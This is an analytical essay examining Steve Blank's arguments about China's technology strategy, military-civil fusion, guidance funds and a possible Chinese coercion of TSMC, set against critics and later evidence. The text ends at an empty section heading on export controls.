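# Steve Blank on China's technology strategy and a US national technology strategy

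## Who is Steve Blank, and why does he see technology as a contest between great powers?

Steve Blank is an American entrepreneur and an adjunct professor at Stanford University who writes and teaches about technology and national security. Since about 2020 he has argued that China's government is carrying out a plan to lead the world in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and other critical technologies, and that the United States has no comparable plan. He wants the US to adopt a national technology strategy, a single government-wide plan that sets priorities among technologies and assigns money and responsibility for them. This would be a form of industrial policy, in which a government plans and supports chosen industries.

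Blank joined the Air Force in 1972 and served in Thailand during the Vietnam War, maintaining electronic warfare equipment that detects and jams enemy radar. In 1978 he moved to Silicon Valley to work for ESL, a military intelligence supplier whose founder, William Perry, later became secretary of defense. Hackford recounts in *Get Out of the Building* (2020) that ESL's technology was well ahead of anything on the commercial market, but Blank saw that he would never influence what got built there and chose a chip startup, Zilog, instead. In *About Steve*, Blank counts eight technology companies in 21 years, two of them "large craters", before he retired in 1999.

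In retirement, Blank developed the ideas behind the Lean Startup method, in which founders treat a business plan as a set of untested guesses, interview customers to check them, and change the product based on the answers. The National Science Foundation adopted his course in 2011 to train scientists who want to commercialize their research. In 2016 he co-founded Hacking for Defense, a course in which student teams apply the same method to national security problems. Nearly 70 universities now teach it and it has helped launch 78 startups, according to Inc.'s *Steve Blank Was Hacking for Defense Before It Was Cool*.

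In 2021 Blank founded Stanford's Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation with Joe Felter, a former Pentagon official, and Raj Shah, who had run the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for military use. The Office of Naval Research was the center's charter sponsor. In *The Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation at Stanford*, Blank credits that office's grants to Stanford 75 years earlier with helping to start what became Silicon Valley. He also advises defense startups and invests in a fund that backs national security companies, as Semafor reported in *Steve Blank laments the state of U.S. defenses* (2023).

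### National power and commercial technology

American strategists use "great power competition" to mean a long-term rivalry between major states over who shapes the world order. The first Trump administration made it central to US strategy in 2017 and 2018. Blank, Felter and Shah first taught a Stanford course called Technology, Innovation and Great Power Competition in 2021. The opening speaker was Jim Mattis, who as defense secretary had led the Pentagon's turn from counterterrorism toward China and Russia. Their 2020 course had dealt only with the military, and they widened it because they had come to think that armed force was only one part of the rivalry.

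Blank explained his reasoning in class notes for West Point's Modern War Institute. He defines national power as a country's "influence and footprint on the world stage" and divides it into seven instruments, abbreviated DIME-FIL: diplomatic, information, military, economic, financial, intelligence and law enforcement. A country can therefore lose power through its alliances or finances even while its army remains the strongest in the world.

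Blank adds that commercial technology now shapes every one of these instruments. In the session on AI, Blank (2021) asked students to consider deepfakes, software that analyzes satellite images, AI-tuned cyberattacks and systems that predict when equipment will need repair. Most of the underlying technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both commercial and military applications. Government directives once drove advances in them, as Blank saw at ESL, but consumer demand now does. If this is right, the country whose companies lead in commercial technology gains an edge in diplomacy, finance and intelligence as well as in war, and a defense ministry cannot make up the difference in its own laboratories.

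Mike Brown, then DIU's director, 
provided the numbers behind the claim about consumer demand as a guest speaker. He told the class that defense-related work had fallen from 36 percent of global research and development fifty years earlier to 4 percent by 2021. Facebook, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple were spending $70.5 billion on research and development, compared with $6.2 billion at the prime contractors, the large established companies that sell weapons systems directly to the Pentagon.

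An 11-to-1 ratio is good evidence that the Pentagon no longer sets the direction of most technical work, but weaker evidence that commercial leadership turns into military strength. Some of what those five companies develop has no obvious military use, and armed forces still have to buy the rest and learn to fight with it. Blank acknowledges this in his frequent complaint that the Pentagon cannot buy commercial systems quickly. The defensible claim is that commercial leadership is necessary for national security, but whether it is decisive depends on what the government does with it.

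McGiffin (2025), in *DIMET*, agrees with Blank that technology multiplies a nation's other strengths, but would count it as a separate instrument alongside the original four of DIME. A president could then assign technology to its own department, much as the State Department handles diplomacy. If technology instead runs through all seven instruments, no existing department can take full responsibility for it, and someone has to coordinate across the whole government, which is roughly what Blank goes on to ask for.

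### The world order as the prize

Blank told his students that the competition is about what kind of order the rest of the century brings, not which nation comes in first. One possibility is a rules-based order, in which international law protects the sovereignty of large and small countries. The other is an "autocratic and dystopian future" that revisionist powers (states that want to overturn the present order) impose on everyone else. In his September 2022 essay *National Industrial Policy*, Blank shortens this to a choice between a Chinese dystopian future and a democratic one.

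Blank thinks Americans were slow to see the choice because they had hoped trade would remove it. For four decades Washington engaged with China, expecting that the country would become freer as it grew richer. "We were terribly naïve," he wrote. In his view, Beijing always had a different agenda, with Deng Xiaoping advising China to hide its capacities and bide its time, and Xi Jinping no longer hiding them.

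Blank makes two claims about China, and the first has better support. It is that China failed to liberalize, which is hard to dispute, and Blank points to its facial-recognition surveillance and its oppression of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in Xinjiang. The second is that China's leaders have spent decades working to replace the US-led order with a "neo-totalitarian model." This is a claim about their intentions abroad, while repression at home is evidence of how the Communist Party governs China. Blank presents the treatment of the Uyghurs as a sign of what a Chinese-led world would be like, but this assumes the connection he would need to show.

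Blank had also written that China "has exploited Western finance and technology". One team of his students studied Chinese investment in American startups with critical technologies. After their interviews, the students still thought the investments were a threat, but they concluded that "the scope of the problem is relatively small". *Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition* (2022), Blank's account of the final presentations, includes the team's initial and final problem statements.

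### Why the United States fell behind

Blank's harshest account of American failure is in the post that announced the course, *Technology, Innovation and Great Power Competition*. For 25 years, he wrote, the United States was the sole superpower and neglected China and a rearmed Russia while its politicians and generals fought terrorists. Companies moved manufacturing to China for better profits, and officials watched intellectual property go there too. Old weapons programs kept their defenders in Congress, among lobbyists, and in a military that promoted people for executing existing plans. He later told Semafor that being the number one superpower carries a "penalty" of 75 years of sunk costs, in doctrine as much as in equipment.

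The 2022 essay adds an economic explanation, arguing that American governments of both parties followed the Chicago School theory that free markets allocate resources best and government should stay out of the way. Investors put their money into social media, e-commerce and gaming, where returns came fastest, and neglected semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and other businesses that need long-term capital. Nobody in government was choosing which industries the country should have, so private equity and venture capital firms chose by default. Blank writes that this was "good enough" while no rival could match American technology. China, by contrast, was setting technology priorities in five-year plans and joining its commercial companies to its defense industry, a policy known as military-civil fusion.

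This is a plausible account of manufacturing, though Blank offers no figures for how much of the decline followed from investors' preferences and how much from lower wages abroad or other causes. But it leaves out a large part of the American system, because the federal government was spending heavily on research throughout the period. The best source for the amounts is an article Blank himself wrote three years later.

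### The 2025 article on American science

In 2022 Blank counted university research among America's advantages over China, but by May 2025 he thought the government was wrecking it. *How the United States Gave Up Being a Science Superpower* (Blank, 2025), first published in Nature, describes a partnership in which federal agencies pay university professors to do research and private investors build companies on the results. The agencies granted universities $59.7 billion in 2023, and donors, industry, states and others brought the total to $108.8 billion. American universities produce more than 1,100 science-based startups each year. The same agencies give technology startups about $4 billion a year in seed grants, and venture capital adds $171 billion.

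Much of the article concerns an accounting rule. Besides the direct costs of a research project, the government pays the university for indirect costs such as laboratory space, safety compliance and administration. They negotiate a rate, usually 50 to 60 percent at research-intensive universities, and apply it to the direct costs. At 50 percent, a project with $100,000 in direct costs brings the university another $50,000, or a third of the total award. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health cut its rate to 15 percent, which would reduce that $50,000 to $15,000. Opponents were fighting the cut in court when Blank wrote. He expected it to cost research universities billions of dollars, reduce the number of startups, and help China, which was already recruiting US-trained scientists.

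He draws the warning from Britain. During the Second World War, Winston Churchill's science adviser, Frederick Lindemann, kept weapons research mostly in government laboratories. Vannevar Bush, who advised Franklin Roosevelt, placed it in universities, which received $9 billion (in 2025 dollars) between 1941 and 1945. American universities kept receiving federal money after the war and an economic boom followed, while Britain never recovered its pre-war scientific lead. The comparison suggests that funding universities helped, but it cannot isolate their effect because, as Blank notes, Britain was also under bombardment and close to bankruptcy, and after the war it nationalized key industries and cut its laboratories' budgets.

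The article also does not fit easily with two of his earlier claims. In 2021 he taught that consumer demand had replaced government as the driver of technology. *No Science, No Startups* (Blank, 2025) traces computers back through semiconductors to quantum mechanics, and so to the kind of basic science that governments now fund. Those views are compatible if the state pays for discoveries and customers decide which products come of them. But then the United States was never quite the free-market experiment described in the 2022 essay, because it had a generous science policy, even though it had no industrial policy for most industries.

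Blank's views on central direction are harder to reconcile. He blames Britain's decline partly on a "top-down, centralized approach" to research, but three years earlier he warned that China's "top-down national industrial policy" was allowing it to out-plan and outspend America. Perhaps central direction helps build industries around known technologies but hinders the discovery of new ones. Blank does not say so in either piece, and anyone drafting a national technology strategy would need to know whether it is true.

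Blank's emphasis has shifted toward the damage the United States does to itself. In *Service in Silicon Valley*, a more recent interview, he told Murawczyk, "At this point, we lead until we decide not to," and compared the science cuts to Ming China burning its own treasure fleet.

### The critics on his own syllabus

Blank and his colleagues included objections to their framing in the course. The first week's reading in 2021 included two articles against it, and the discussion questions covered whether "great power competition" accurately describes US relations with China and Russia and whether the phrase serves American interests. For the session on AI, they assigned Paul Scharre's "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory".

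In *This Is Not a Great-Power Competition*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2019 and later reprinted by Al Majalla, the political scientist Michael Mazarr takes "great-power competition" to mean the way European empires behaved from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth. Several roughly equal powers kept changing sides, faced few rules and settled their disputes by war. Today, he argues, the United States is still predominant and China is its one near-equal, while most other strong states are democracies that do not fear one another. Institutions and treaties regulate their dealings. Nuclear weapons have made wars of conquest against great powers unrealistic, so rivals compete mainly through economics, politics and information. Mazarr fears that policymakers who miss these differences will treat Russia, which wants to disrupt the US-led order, like China, which wants to take America's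 place at the center of it. He also expects them to rely too much on the military and throw away the leadership of a large bloc of rule-following states.

Mazarr wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which made his remark that military adventurism had become "strikingly rare" much less convincing. But he and Blank are closer on the means of competition than their titles suggest. DIME-FIL is a case against thinking only about armies, and Blank also describes a China that works through trade, investment and information.

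The worry about grouping Russia and China together is stronger. A commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank, accepts the Pentagon's change of focus but points out that East Asia calls primarily for naval and air forces, while Eastern Europe calls for more ground forces. Using one label for both therefore makes it harder to set priorities. Blank's course gave each country its own week, but when he writes for a wider audience he tends to group them as "autocratic regimes like China and Russia".

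Blank has come to hold a fear about alliances similar to Mazarr's, though for different reasons. He always listed alliances as part of national power. His 2026 post, *Elon Musk Just Gave Europe a Reason to Replace American Technology*, described the reaction in London after restrictions on Ukraine's use of Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network. Citing the Wall Street Journal, he attributed the restrictions to Musk personally. He reported that European officials now saw the United States as an unreliable supplier and were asking what would happen if other American companies cut them off. This is a problem for his theory as well as for American exporters. If private companies hold the technology on which national power rests, a single executive can damage a country's relations with its allies without asking its government.

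Emma Ashford, a foreign policy scholar, wrote the other assigned article, "Great Power Competition Is a Recipe for Disaster". In a passage that the Atlantic Council reproduced, she complains that most commentators skip the big questions: "Why are we competing? Competing over what?" She developed the case that July in *When Donald Met Washington*. Ashford (2021) calls the idea "more slogan than policy" because the Trump administration used it both to describe the world and as a strategy for dealing with it. She observes that all states are revisionist in some ways, as the United States was when it invaded Iraq, and that nobody knows how far China's ambitions extend. She mainly fears a security dilemma, in which one state arms to deter another, the other sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. She concedes that it would be just as wrong to assume that China's intentions are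 benign. Van Jackson and Michael Brenes, whom Lawfare interviewed about their book *The Rivalry Peril*, have since argued that the competition threatens peace and weakens democracy.

Blank's answer to "competing over what?" is the world order, but that could cover very different aims. Ashford notes that the possible aims run from the collective defense of liberal democracy, which she finds reasonable, to the collapse of the regime in Beijing, which she finds dangerous. Blank seems to want the former, since he wrote in 2021 that "Coexistence with China will involve competition but also cooperation." But he named no field in which the two countries should cooperate, and his next sentence was about the "demonstrated resolve" that America and its allies would need. Ashford objects that displays of resolve can themselves set off the spiral. Blank's class notes don't address this objection, although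 he did ask his students to weigh the risks of treating China as a competitor against the risks of not doing so.

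## What does Blank say China is doing, and how well does it hold up?

Blank first wrote about China at length in 2013, after a week there promoting the Chinese edition of his startup manual. He published five posts about the trip and warned readers that a week had given him only a cursory view. Most of what impressed him was in Zhongguancun, the Beijing district where software startups work beside China's two top universities. People in other cities where he had taught, including Helsinki and Santiago, wondered how to become the next Silicon Valley, but he wrote in *China – The Sleeper Awakens* that "Beijing is already there."

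Blank gave the Chinese state much of the credit. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran the Torch Program, which had built 54 science and technology parks with about 60,000 companies and 8 million employees. According to his post on Torch, the parks contributed 7 percent of China's GDP and close to half of its research and development spending. More than a thousand incubators offered startups office space, and a seed fund gave grants of $150,000 to $250,000. In 2007 the government added a Venture Guiding Fund, which bought minority stakes in venture capital firms, invested alongside them and covered some of their losses. This was an early version of the guidance funds that Blank later treated as a threat. In 2013 he called Torch the most successful entrepreneurial program in the world and liked that officials had "run [it] like a startup", changing course as they learned.

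Blank had doubts about Beijing's startups. Their founders had spent a decade copying American business models in a market that censorship closed to American rivals, and they asked him how to learn to be creative. He thought the deeper problem was political, and wrote that "unless you can speak truth to power, you'll never have an innovation economy."

By 2020 Blank's doubts had mostly gone and his admiration had turned into alarm. In "The Coming Chip Wars", an essay for War on the Rocks, he described Made in China 2025, the government's plan to move the country's factories from low-tech products into ten advanced industries, including AI, robotics, electric cars and chips. He insisted that this was "a massive national effort", not an empty announcement. His 2013 posts had already described startups as a side effect of the science spending China needed for advanced weapons, much as Silicon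 Valley had grown out of American spending in the Cold War. After 2020 he added an account of how the civilian and military parts of China's effort fit together.

### The system as Blank describes it

The process starts with the five-year plans. In his 2022 essay on industrial policy, Blank wrote that China had used the last three to make semiconductors, supercomputers, AI, quantum technology, space and biotechnology national priorities. Guidance funds then supply the money, with central and local agencies investing alongside private venture capital and state-owned companies. Military-civil fusion passes the results to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Blank, Shah and Felter wrote in *Regaining America's Technological Edge*, an article from the start of the Biden administration, that China had "torn down the barriers" between the PLA and the country's companies and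 universities.

The same article explains why companies go along. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens and companies to cooperate with state defense and intelligence work, and the Communist Party is placing its leadership inside private businesses as well as state-owned ones. The article interprets the party's "takedown" of Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and Ant Group, as a warning to every Chinese chief executive that size offers no protection. Its conclusion for Western companies facing a Chinese rival is that "you're competing against the Chinese government," not an individual company.

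Blank conceded in 2022 that Chinese technology investment had at times been "redundant and wasteful". He also saw "a few cracks": the party had detained some of its most successful entrepreneurs and investors and cracked down on gaming and online tutoring, and fewer companies were listing on Shanghai's Nasdaq-style market.

So Blank presents the party's treatment of entrepreneurs first as a reason to fear China and then as a reason to doubt its strength. Both could be right, since a government can tighten its hold on existing companies while discouraging people from founding new ones. The first article even argues that total government control of innovation was an inherent weakness of the Soviet Union. But Blank never weighs the two effects against each other, so it is hard to know whether Ma's fall made China a stronger or weaker competitor.

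### How large are the guidance funds?

Blank's essay put the funds at more than $700 billion in 2022. A year later, *Reorganizing the DoD to Deter China and Win in the Ukraine*, a Defense News article by Blank, Felter and Newell, put them at $900 billion. Neither piece distinguishes between what the funds hoped to raise, what they raised and what they spent. The second also calls the whole sum "private capital", although Blank had earlier described the funds as a mix of private money and money from government agencies and state-owned companies.

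*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), written by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a much smaller number. It counts over 35 funds dedicated to military-civil fusion since 2015, with anticipated funding of about $68.5 billion over several years. That is a tenth of Blank's lower figure, and the funds are unlikely to have grown tenfold in under two years. More likely, Blank's total covers guidance funds of every kind, including those for industries only loosely connected to the PLA, and he labels them all "Civil/Military Guidance Funds". If so, his number gives some indication of the scale of Chinese industrial policy but greatly overstates the money set aside for fusion.

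Even the $68.5 billion is a target. Kania and Laskai found some evidence that the funds do not spend everything they raise and may claim to have raised more than they did. They also suspected that some funds pass money back to the state-owned defense companies whose dominance fusion is supposed to reduce. In testimony two years later, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) repeated that announced amounts do not necessarily match investments and that nobody could clearly identify the returns.

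Blank himself warned readers in 2013 that Chinese financial statistics were "usually unreliable", after he found different totals for the same venture capital deals in two sources. The $900 billion figure deserves the same caution, and it should not be compared with a Pentagon budget or a year of American venture investment as if China had spent it.

### Did China copy Ash Carter?

The Defense News article says that China took up fusion by "copying SecDef Ash Carter's 2015 strategy". Carter, Barack Obama's last defense secretary, wanted the Pentagon to work with commercial technology companies. He announced new partnerships on a visit to Silicon Valley, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*. CISAC's event notice, *Rewiring the Pentagon* (2015), dates his Stanford lecture to April 23, 2015.

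Six weeks earlier, on March 12, Xi Jinping had told the PLA's delegates at the annual legislative session to carry out a strategy of civil-military integration, as Beijing Review (2015) reported. According to NDU Press (2019), the US National Defense University's publisher, he announced that same month that he was raising it to a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later.

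The policy is also far older than either man's term in office. Deng Xiaoping began calling for civil-military integration in 1978, at first to turn military resources toward rebuilding the civilian economy. Kania tells this history in The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, which also supports part of Blank's claim. Chinese defense scholars have studied American practice for decades and still cite a mid-1990s report on civil-military integration by the US Congress's technology office. In 2017 the PLA set up a small "rapid response" group in Shenzhen to find commercial technology, and some Chinese reports called it "China's DIUx", after the original name of the Defense Innovation Unit. Kania thinks the American office was its likely inspiration.

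China therefore seems to have copied one of Carter's instruments after it already had the strategy. Blank's 2013 account, in which China was following the path the United States took in the Cold War, fits the history better. It also makes the two countries look more alike than he now suggests. Blank wrote in 2022 that the US "has nothing comparable" to China's system, yet CNAS reports that Chinese leaders and experts regard the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion. They are thinking of the long collaboration among American universities, companies and defense agencies that produced GPS, stealth and the internet.

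### Does fusion work?

Blank writes about fusion as something China has already accomplished. In 2021 Kania and Laskai called it "primarily aspirational". On this reading, Xi kept talking about fusion because it was going badly. By the Chinese estimates Kania and Laskai cite, only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did any defense work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. State-owned conglomerates kept their monopolies in weapons production. Private firms complained about licenses, secrecy rules and slow procurement, much as American startups complain about the Pentagon.

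Kania and Laskai also disagree that the law makes companies take part in fusion. China's security laws impose broad and vague duties to help the state, but the two found no statute that compels participation, and a draft law on fusion had made little progress since 2018. They grant that the party can force a company to hand over a technology whether or not a law says so, but they doubt that this works as a routine. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and officials cannot order that many firms to collaborate well. Companies also find ways to stall, as the ride-hailing company Didi did when it responded to a regulator's request for user data by printing the data out on paper.

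Blank's point still holds for a foreign government deciding whether to trust a Chinese supplier with sensitive data. That government has to consider what Beijing could demand in the worst case, and CNAS agrees. But what the state could seize from one company is a poor guide to how much technology the PLA gets from thousands of them.

Kania sounded more worried in 2023. The PLA had kept exceeding outside predictions, and she now called fusion a "critical enabler" of China's rise as a military power. She saw more progress in newer fields such as drones and space than in traditional weapons. She still thought the share of companies doing defense work was limited, although it appeared to have risen since 2019, but she noted that a few good suppliers can matter more than the total number. Her judgment deserves weight, but she wrote or co-wrote all three of these sceptical accounts, so they don't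 independently confirm each other.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, calls for improving "green channels" that speed civilian technology into military use. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang sees the need for such exceptional measures as a hint that the ordinary route is still blocked, nine years after Xi created a commission to clear it. One obstacle has been corruption, which had "stymied" coordination between the PLA and the defense industry, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Struggles to Keep Military Construction Reform on Course at Two Sessions* (2025). Inferring failure from a repeated policy is somewhat speculative, since governments also repeat policies that work. Tang also concludes that because the PLA improved substantially over the past decade despite the delays, it could improve faster if Xi's new regulations succeed.

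### Industrial policy has a better record

Blank's account of civilian industry is better supported. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (November 2025) that China had overcome its earlier industrial policy failures through planning, massive state funding and a willingness to adjust policies while carrying them out. It argues that gains in one industry spread to others. BYD, for example, moved from cellphone batteries to vehicle batteries and became one of the world's leading electric carmakers. Demand for electric cars in turn led to improvements in batteries and in the laser sensors that autonomous machines use.

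Blank describes a "top-down" system, but a study the Commission cites found that local governments issue over 80 percent of China's industrial policies. Beijing sets the targets, and local officials try different ways to reach them. In the early 2010s, dozens of cities offered subsidies and cheap land to electric vehicle companies, and in 2024 over 100 brands were still selling electric and hybrid cars. One consultancy expects 15 Chinese electric brands to remain by 2030. This process wastes a great deal of money, but the companies that survive the price wars can compete anywhere. Blank counts waste among China's limits, but the Commission's evidence suggests that some of it is the cost of finding the strongest firms.

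That is closer to the Torch Program he admired in 2013 than to the system he warned about in 2022. Much of China's direction is also not very central, which may explain how he could blame central direction for Britain's scientific decline and still fear it in China. But this arrangement may not last. The Commission reports that Xi has been moving decisions back to Beijing and that local officials have become more afraid to experiment.

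The Commission's verdict calls for caution too. The Commission built its case studies around industries in which China has done well or looks likely to, and it admits that the rest of the economy is weak. Foreign companies deserve some of the credit. Apple placed its own engineers inside Chinese suppliers, many of which later sold to Apple's Chinese competitors. Tesla developed a giant casting machine with a Chinese partner, which then reportedly shared the technology with Xiaomi, a newer carmaker. The only Chinese-owned company among the world's ten largest industrial robot makers is Kuka, a German company that the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought in 2016.

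Still, if the Commission is right that China now leads global innovation in many of the sectors it targeted, Blank's 2013 rule about speaking truth to power was too strong. A country can evidently become very good at batteries and electric cars without letting its citizens dissent. But the Commission's evidence is mostly about manufacturing, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of basic science.

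The Commission's findings also help test the claim that an American firm competes against the Chinese government. Much of this claim holds up. Chinese subsidies help exporters undercut foreign rivals, and officials have long demanded technology in exchange for access to the market. In a 2024 survey, 40 percent of the American multinationals that shared technology with Chinese partners said the government had compelled them to. But the government alone did not make BYD formidable. BYD also had to survive a hundred domestic competitors. Blank was familiar with this kind of competition, and in 2013 he described Beijing's software market as "ruthless and relentless". An American company that thinks only about subsidies will underestimate the Chinese firms that survive such competition.

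This contradicts the CNAS report less than it might seem to, because Kania and Laskai asked whether the PLA could draw on China's commercial economy, while the Commission asked whether the state could build that economy up. The Commission itself lists bureaucracy and weak incentives at state-owned defense companies among the problems that China's leaders are trying to solve. Blank tends to treat the two questions as one, and so to count every success in electric cars or robotics as a success for the PLA.

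### Artificial intelligence

Blank (2022) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence is a once-in-a lifetime commercial and defense game changer*, an explainer that Stanford's Gordian Knot Center also issued, that AI could change the balance of military power. His evidence that the technology had arrived was that more than 30 times as many AI patents were filed in 2021 as in 2015. He has claimed less about Chinese AI in particular than his general alarm might suggest. He lists AI as a priority of China's five-year plans and Made in China 2025. But when he listed China's "strategic surprises" in his 2022 essay, he named hypersonic weapons, missiles that can hit aircraft carriers, space, chips, supercomputers and biotechnology, but not AI.

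Much of China's AI policy concerns ordinary industry. The 2017 national plan gives broad support to factory automation and self-driving vehicles, and so helps many of the same companies as Made in China 2025, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. One motive is that China's workforce is shrinking and its leaders want machines to fill the gap. The government also picked a "national team" of companies and gave each a field. CNAS lists Baidu for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.

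The military is also interested. Baidu set up a joint laboratory with a state-owned defense conglomerate to apply AI to command and control. The PLA's Rocket Force has sponsored a contest in recognizing objects in images, which could help automate targeting, and the Shenzhen group has supported work on drone swarms, as Kania told the Commission. These projects are good evidence of what the PLA wants from AI, but much weaker evidence of what its units can use.

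The leading AI companies are also awkward partners for the PLA. CNAS reported in 2021 that any firm with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong, was ineligible for the licenses needed to participate fully in fusion, although officials might make exceptions for especially valuable companies. Firms that sell abroad also had reason to avoid visible military work, which could drive away foreign customers. One security company, Qihoo 360, gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty. The 2026 plan puts more pressure on this arrangement. By Tang's count, it is the first five-year plan under Xi to mention "unmanned and intelligent warfare", and the civilian companies that the green channels are meant to bring in have much of the relevant technology.

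## What did Blank warn about Taiwan's chip factories, and what has happened since?

Blank's most detailed forecast about China concerns Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. In 2020 its chips went into iPhones, cars, game consoles and, by Blank's account, almost every weapon system built this century. American companies bought about 60 percent of them. In June of that year Blank warned that China might cut off this supply without invading Taiwan. He first made the case in *The Chip Wars of the 21st Century*, published in War on the Rocks, and a week later posted a longer version, *The Coming Chip Wars*, on his blog.

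Blank compared advanced chip manufacturing to oil in the twentieth century, because the country that controls it can "throttle the military and economic power of others." The United States had just done this to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. The Commerce Department had ordered foreign chipmakers that use American technology to apply for a license before selling to Huawei. The order was aimed at TSMC, Huawei's main source of advanced chips.

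China had anticipated this weakness and planned to meet its own demand for chips by 2030. A guidance fund for the industry, known as the Big Fund, had raised $22 billion in 2014 and another $29 billion in 2019. Blank wrote that the fund had used the $51 billion to start more than 70 projects, and that China's share of the world's chip production had risen from zero to 16 percent, though the quality of its chips was still low.

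### From negotiation to missiles

Blank guessed at four Chinese goals and ranked them by how much Beijing would like them. China would most like to restore Huawei's access to TSMC. If that failed, it would try to keep the restrictions from getting worse. Its third choice would be to persuade TSMC or Taiwan to give China sole access to the factories. Its last would be to make sure nobody could use them.

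Negotiation might achieve the first two. Huawei could accept limits on its network equipment, which brought in 34 percent of its revenue, and keep the rest of its business. But China would have to back down. Blank feared Washington would instead go further, barring TSMC from serving more Chinese companies or banning sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing might then decide it was in an economic war and start working out how to force TSMC to obey.

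Blank suggested that China could begin with disinformation. It would call the United States the aggressor, declare Taiwan a Chinese province, and announce an embargo on TSMC's sales to American companies. It would tell the Taiwanese that America wouldn't go to war over a semiconductor company, and perhaps promise not to invade if they complied. Blank thought Taiwan would probably refuse. China might then start a trade war, as it had with South Korea over an American missile defense system and with Australia over an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. A more extreme option was to sabotage the factories.

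After that, China could nationalize TSMC's two less advanced factories on the mainland and fire a precision missile at one of the older ones in Taiwan. It could announce that it would destroy another factory every week until TSMC agreed to sell only to China.

Blank considered an invasion or blockade "extremely unlikely" because it carried the highest risk of an American military response. He was much less sure that Washington would respond to the smaller steps. When China took Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012, he wrote, the United States "did nothing but send a nasty note." If the United States lost TSMC, it would have to turn to Intel, Samsung or GlobalFoundries. He expected recovery to cost tens of billions of dollars and take three to five years or longer, or at least three years in the War on the Rocks version.

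TSMC had announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona that May, but Blank thought it was far too small to help. It would process 250,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a year, compared with 13 million in Taiwan. He called this 3 percent of TSMC's Taiwanese capacity, but these figures give 1.9 percent, and either way one plant could not replace Taiwan's production.

### Would China gain from destroying TSMC?

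The scenario depends on Blank's claim that China could destroy every TSMC factory in Taiwan and still have a "net win", because it would have advanced foundries and American companies would not. That claim conflicts with his own figures. China used 61 percent of the world's chips, partly in products for export, and imported about $310 billion worth in 2018, so its electronics factories would be among the first to run short.

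According to an account on longform.social, a confidential 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, estimated that losing all of Taiwan's chips would reduce US economic output by 11 percent and China's by 16 percent. These figures are secondhand and need caution, but they fit Blank's import data better than his conclusion does.

The claim that China would still have advanced foundries is also weak. Blank wrote in the same essay that Chinese chips were low in quality and that China's inability to make the most advanced ones was its "strategic Achilles Heel." If TSMC's factories in Taiwan disappeared, the best remaining foundry would belong to Samsung, in South Korea, an American ally. Blank lists Samsung among America's alternatives but does not consider how that would affect China's supposed lead.

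Even Blank's 16 percent figure may overstate Chinese companies' production, because it may include foreign-owned factories in China, such as TSMC's. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, cites a finding by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese firms made only 5.9 percent of the chips used in China in 2020, against a government target of 40 percent. If China uses 61 percent of the world's chips, Chinese firms' share comes to less than 4 percent of the world total.

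The Big Fund also wasted money. About 50,000 Chinese businesses registered as "semiconductor-related" in 2020, some of them restaurants and property developers. One chipmaker in Wuhan reportedly took in $1.9 billion from government investors, banks and contractors before it failed, and its founder knew nothing about semiconductors.

A better argument for the "net win", which Blank does not make, is that a country that cannot buy TSMC's best chips loses less when the factories that make them are destroyed. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) reports that by September 2026 American controls were keeping TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies. Taiwan's leaders sometimes speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that China will not attack an island whose chips it needs. Each new restriction weakens that shield a little. It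 still offers some protection because Chinese factories need ordinary chips and assemble foreign products that contain advanced ones.

### The reply from Defense Priorities

The think tank's 2022 paper opens by quoting Blank's oil comparison, then argues that fears of China seizing Taiwan's chip industry are overblown because China could capture every factory intact and still be unable to keep them running. A foundry needs a constant supply of machines, parts and chemicals from the United States and its allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on wafers, and an industry study counted at least 50 such bottlenecks, most of them in the US or allied countries.

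Most of this answers people who fear an invasion, which Blank did not expect. But it also makes the third goal he attributed to China less useful. If TSMC agreed under pressure to sell only to China, it would still need ASML's machines and Japanese chemicals. Similarly, Washington could cut off Huawei in 2020 although, as Defense Priorities notes, no company in the United States was making advanced processors even two years later. Washington's power came from the American technology used in foreign factories. Oil is a poor comparison because whoever holds an oil field can pump it with equipment from many suppliers.

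The paper supports Blank's view that a cutoff would be terrible. It cites an estimate that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Against that estimate, Blank's timetable looks reasonable but his "tens of billions" looks low, although he was counting only what America would need.

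Both also want more chip factories outside Taiwan, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Blank thought that weak American responses had emboldened China, and suggested that a carrier group at Scarborough Shoal might have stopped it. Defense Priorities argues that a military buildup could convince Beijing that its chance to take Taiwan is slipping away, and so cause the war it was meant to prevent. It would rather ease tensions and allow time to build the new factories. But Blank also feared that American pressure, in his case over chips, would provoke China into acting.

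### The controls came, but the retaliation he feared did not

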